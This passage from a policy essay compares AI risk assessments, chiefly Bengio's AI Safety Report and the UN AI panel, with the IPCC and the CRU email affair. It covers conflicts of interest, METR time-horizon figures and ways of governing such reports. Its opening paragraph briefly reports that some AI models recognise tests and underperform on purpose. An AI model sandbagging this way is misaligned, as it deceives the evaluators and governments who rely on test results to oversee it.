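AI assessments differ from the climate case in two further ways. First, an AI company may gain from making its model look safe or powerful, whereas a weather service gains nothing from reporting a warmer July. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, worried that developers publicise their successes more than their failures. Second, unlike thermometers, some AI models can distinguish a test from ordinary use, and in experiments some have performed below their real ability. Even full access to a company's results might not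 reveal how its model behaves outside the test.

One lesson from CRU's missing station list still applies to AI assessments. An equivalent list for AI would give, for each important finding, the model version tested, who tested it and under what conditions, and whether the report's writers saw the results or only a summary. Bengio's team provides some of this information by putting an asterisk beside references to work by AI companies.

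Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could collect companies' data, remove sensitive details and pass the rest to scientists. Participants in Jackson's workshop had a similar idea, based on an aviation reporting system, which NASA runs because companies hesitated to share information directly with their regulator. They also wanted different audiences to get different amounts of detail, since a full description of a possible attack could help an attacker.

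This would give the writers better evidence, but it could also put them in Jones's position, asking readers to trust records that the writers had promised not to release. The interim AI Safety Report relied only on published sources, which excluded a lot of evidence but lets readers look up what it cites. An intermediary could preserve this advantage by publishing combined figures and its method, which the writers would cite like any other source. The UK AI Security Institute should not be the intermediary while it also helps run the report's Secretariat.

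### Bengio's opinions and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio had taken a public position on AI before Britain asked him to lead its report. In March 2023 he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The letter asked developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which he co-wrote in *Science* in 2024 when he was already the report's Chair, called for stronger government oversight. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer kinds of AI. That October he signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people, to last until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it.

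Pachauri got into trouble for supporting a carbon dioxide target, even though he had no power to rewrite a chapter to suit it. Bengio, as Chair, has the final say on his report's text, and he has supported a ban on the technology it assesses. Readers who doubt that people could lose control of AI therefore have an obvious reason to ask whether he weighed the evidence for their view fairly.

Bengio's opinions are a bias under the IPCC's distinction between bias and conflicts of interest, and colleagues with other views can balance them. His tie to LawZero may be a conflict of interest, because if a report makes AI look more dangerous, donors and governments may give more money to safety research, including LawZero's. TERI was in a similar position when it accepted fees from companies with an interest in climate policy. No evidence suggests that LawZero's interests have changed a finding, and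 the report prints its name next to Bengio's. But the contributors' page does not list LawZero's funders or state whether it pays him.

There is a good defence of Bengio as Chair. Few people know the subject as well as he does, and most of the others who do also hold opinions about it. His team includes people with quite different views, such as the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, who has argued that AI will probably change society gradually, like earlier technologies. The text is also often restrained. In February 2026 it stated that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, and in one of its four scenarios for 2030, progress stalls.

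Bengio co-chairs the UN panel but doesn't have the final say. Yet the panel's language about control is more alarming than the AI Safety Report's. It warns of "catastrophic outcomes" if risk management falls too far behind AI's abilities. The panel had newer evidence, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little support to the idea that the alarm comes from Bengio alone.

The experiments on advocacy did not test anyone in Bengio's position. The IPCC's lesson about its chair applies more strongly to Bengio than it did to Pachauri, because Bengio controls the wording of the AI report. Adding a second chair with different views would deal with much of the problem, and publishing LawZero's donors and any payments to Bengio would deal with most of the rest.

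### From half an hour to 27 hours

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Comparing the two figures would suggest that AI agents had improved more than fiftyfold in nine months.

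February's half-hour and November's 27 hours are different measurements. METR estimates how long a set of tasks takes skilled people, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and works out how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. The half-hour was the horizon for 80% success, and the 27 hours was the horizon for 50%. Every model has both horizons, and the 50% horizon is always longer.

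The February report also gave a 50% figure, just over two hours. METR's figure for March 2025 had been about an hour. The fair comparison is therefore between two hours and 27 hours, about a twelvefold increase. That is still much faster than the trend used in the report, in which the horizon doubled every seven months and two hours would have become about seven hours within a year. METR now estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

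Even this comparison is imperfect, because METR's November figure came from a new and harder set of tasks. The figure is also weak evidence about performance on jobs with vague goals and no checkable answer. In the February figures, the 50% horizon was four or five times as long as the 80% horizon. If that ratio still held in November, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have completed about 80% of tasks that take around six hours. That is a rough guess, since the ratio can vary between models.

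An assessment should report both the 50% and 80% success rates, because readers worry about different things. An employer who wants to hand over work without checking it will want at least 80%, and probably much more. Someone worried about cyberattacks may care more about the 50% figure, because an attacker who fails can often try again.

The UN AI Panel's July report includes a chart of METR's time horizons, but neither the labels nor the caption gives the success rate. This is the same kind of mistake as the omission in Jones's 1999 graph, though less serious because the panel removed no data. A reader who compared the chart with the half-hour figure from February would be badly misled.

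Forecasts can go out of date just as quickly. The February report quoted experts who gave even odds that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics problems, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In July, the UN panel reported a score of 88%. The forecasts and the reported score may not cover exactly the same problems, but the experts had plainly expected slower progress. By contrast, nobody could properly check the IPCC's sea-level projections from the 1990s for decades.

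The IPCC's procedure for corrections does not cover outdated findings. AI assessments need to date each claim about what models can do and revise it when something important happens. The participants in Jackson's workshop mostly agreed, suggesting that a much more capable model or a new kind of attack should prompt an update regardless of the schedule.

Assessors have a competing need for measures that stay the same. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* argues that governments can't tell whether a policy is working unless they can compare risks from one year to the next. But AI models soon score almost perfectly on old tests, which then can't measure further progress. Assessors could report results from the old and new tests together for a year, much as a weather service runs two thermometers side by side before retiring one.

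### Whether AI needs an IPCC

The AI bodies have largely answered the most obvious objection to copying the IPCC, which was that it would take too long. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* counts almost a decade from the first scientific meeting at Villach, in 1980, to the IPCC's launch, and another two years to its first report. Some people in the AI industry were meanwhile predicting human-level AI within three years. Bengio's interim report came out six months after the Bletchley summit, and the UN panel published within a year of its creation. Neither had to wait for governments to approve a text.

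In August 2024, before the UN had settled what kind of panel to create, Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate reports, with governments involved in only one. They argued that no single body could be quick, technically deep and acceptable to every country. For the first report, the UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists worked through AI's benefits and risks together over several years. Independent scientists would write the second, a faster annual report on the most advanced systems. It would have a permanent host, perhaps the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, or the International Science Council.

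Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against a purely scientific process, because its reports might include less about serious risks and still not win governments' commitment. The UN AI Panel is close to such a process. It resembles the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports don't need governments' approval. Pouget and colleagues thought that arrangement suited radiation because the science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions, neither of which is true of AI.

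Independent scientists now produce two annual reports, but governments have nowhere to work through the findings together. A full approval process would fill that gap, but it would be a heavy burden, given that the IPCC's members can't even agree on a timetable. Governments could instead approve a page or two of basic findings, such as what AI systems have done in tests. Approval has worked best at the IPCC for findings of that kind.

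Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates synthesizing evidence, the ordinary work of an assessment, from forming a consensus, which means finding out what experts agree on and helping them agree on more. The IPCC does both. Bommasani thinks the AI Safety Report does the first job better than anyone else and should continue. For the second, Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to use a standing working group, debates, and surveys before and after each meeting. It could start with technical questions that laws already depend on, such as which tests of AI models are reliable.

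This distinction is useful because the AI Safety Report has begun to blur it. Bengio's team writes that there is "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings, but includes a disclaimer that the report may not represent the views of any particular contributor. Readers can't tell how many contributors agree with each finding. They could learn this from a survey of the kind Bommasani proposes. NeurIPS, however, depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani admits this and thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage the problem.

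IPCC scientists could not stop the deletions in Berlin, so Bommasani is too generous in writing that they can veto changes that misrepresent the consensus. But Bommasani accepts that the search for consensus may push extreme possibilities aside. This would be a serious flaw in a report on AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

Jackson and colleagues report the same worry from their workshop, where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the chance of disasters involving AI. The participants liked the IPCC's practice of drawing on many independent models. But they thought its need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that wanted cautious estimates, and had led it to understate the pace of climate change. The evidence on understatement is more mixed than they suggested. Their point about pressure is stronger, because both AI companies and the countries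 competing to lead in AI have reasons to play down the risks.

They suggested keeping several risk models and showing where the models disagree. Two models might give very different estimates of the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks and still rank the same safeguard first, which would be enough for a government choosing between safeguards. But nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they describe, because none has happened. Many of the inputs would be experts' guesses, and a precise figure could make those guesses look like measurements.

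A different objection is that assessments can become an excuse for doing nothing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) value evidence but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used such demands to delay action. They propose starting with laws that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies document their systems and report incidents.

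CRU's history supports part of this argument but complicates the rest, because a demand for evidence can be reasonable even when the person making it hopes for delay. Some people behind the July 2009 requests probably wanted to burden the scientists more than to learn anything. But the earlier requests for the station list were reasonable, and CRU harmed itself by resisting them.

Casper's proposal is also a policy recommendation, so neither AI body could adopt it. They could still describe what information is missing, who holds it, and what governments have learned where the law requires disclosure. Bengio's team already lists gaps in the evidence throughout its report. Naming who holds the missing evidence would make those lists much more useful to a minister.

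### A leak drill

Suppose that in spring 2027 somebody publishes two years of private messages between the people writing an AI assessment. In one message, a writer asks a colleague to "lose the 50% line, it looks like hype". In another, a writer reports that a company's comments on its safeguards "are all in now". Within a day, critics make the same accusations that CRU faced.

| Accusation against CRU | AI version | Record that would answer it | What the AI bodies make public |
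|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated its data and blocked checks | Writers chose figures to exaggerate or play down progress | Data and code for each chart, with model versions and test conditions | The source of each chart, from which readers must get the data |
| Hid the decline in a graph | Writers dropped an awkward line from a chart | Earlier versions, with a reason for each change | Final charts |
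| Pressed journals to reject papers | Writers pressed reviewers, or companies pressed writers | Every reviewer's comments and the replies | Reviewers' names for the AI Safety Report, without their comments |
| Kept opposing papers out of the IPCC's report | Writers ignored studies they disliked | A list of disputed studies, with reasons for leaving any out | Reference lists and general disclaimers |
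| Evaded requests and deleted emails | Writers used messages that delete themselves | A rule on keeping messages and a log of requests | Apparently neither |

The first message might be innocent. Perhaps the line repeated another chart, or came from tests the team no longer trusted. An earlier draft with a dated note would settle the question in minutes. Without one, the writer would have to explain what the message meant, as Jones did, and whether people believed the explanation would depend on what they already thought of the report.

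The second message is more dangerous. The critics would be right if the company had persuaded the team to describe a weak safeguard as promising, but nobody would care if it had only corrected the name of a test. Readers could tell which had happened only from the company's comments and the team's replies. Briffa could answer the accusation about his journal because he still had the rest of the correspondence.

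Freedom of information law would help only some of the people asking questions. The British Act covers government departments, so people could use it to request messages held by the Secretariat's staff at the UK AI Security Institute, subject to the usual exemptions. The Act would probably not cover messages on a writer's phone in Montreal, and national information laws do not bind the UN.

Either body could publish reviewers' comments and its replies alongside its next report, as the IPCC does. Both need a rule on keeping messages before then, because nobody can recover a deleted conversation after accusations begin.
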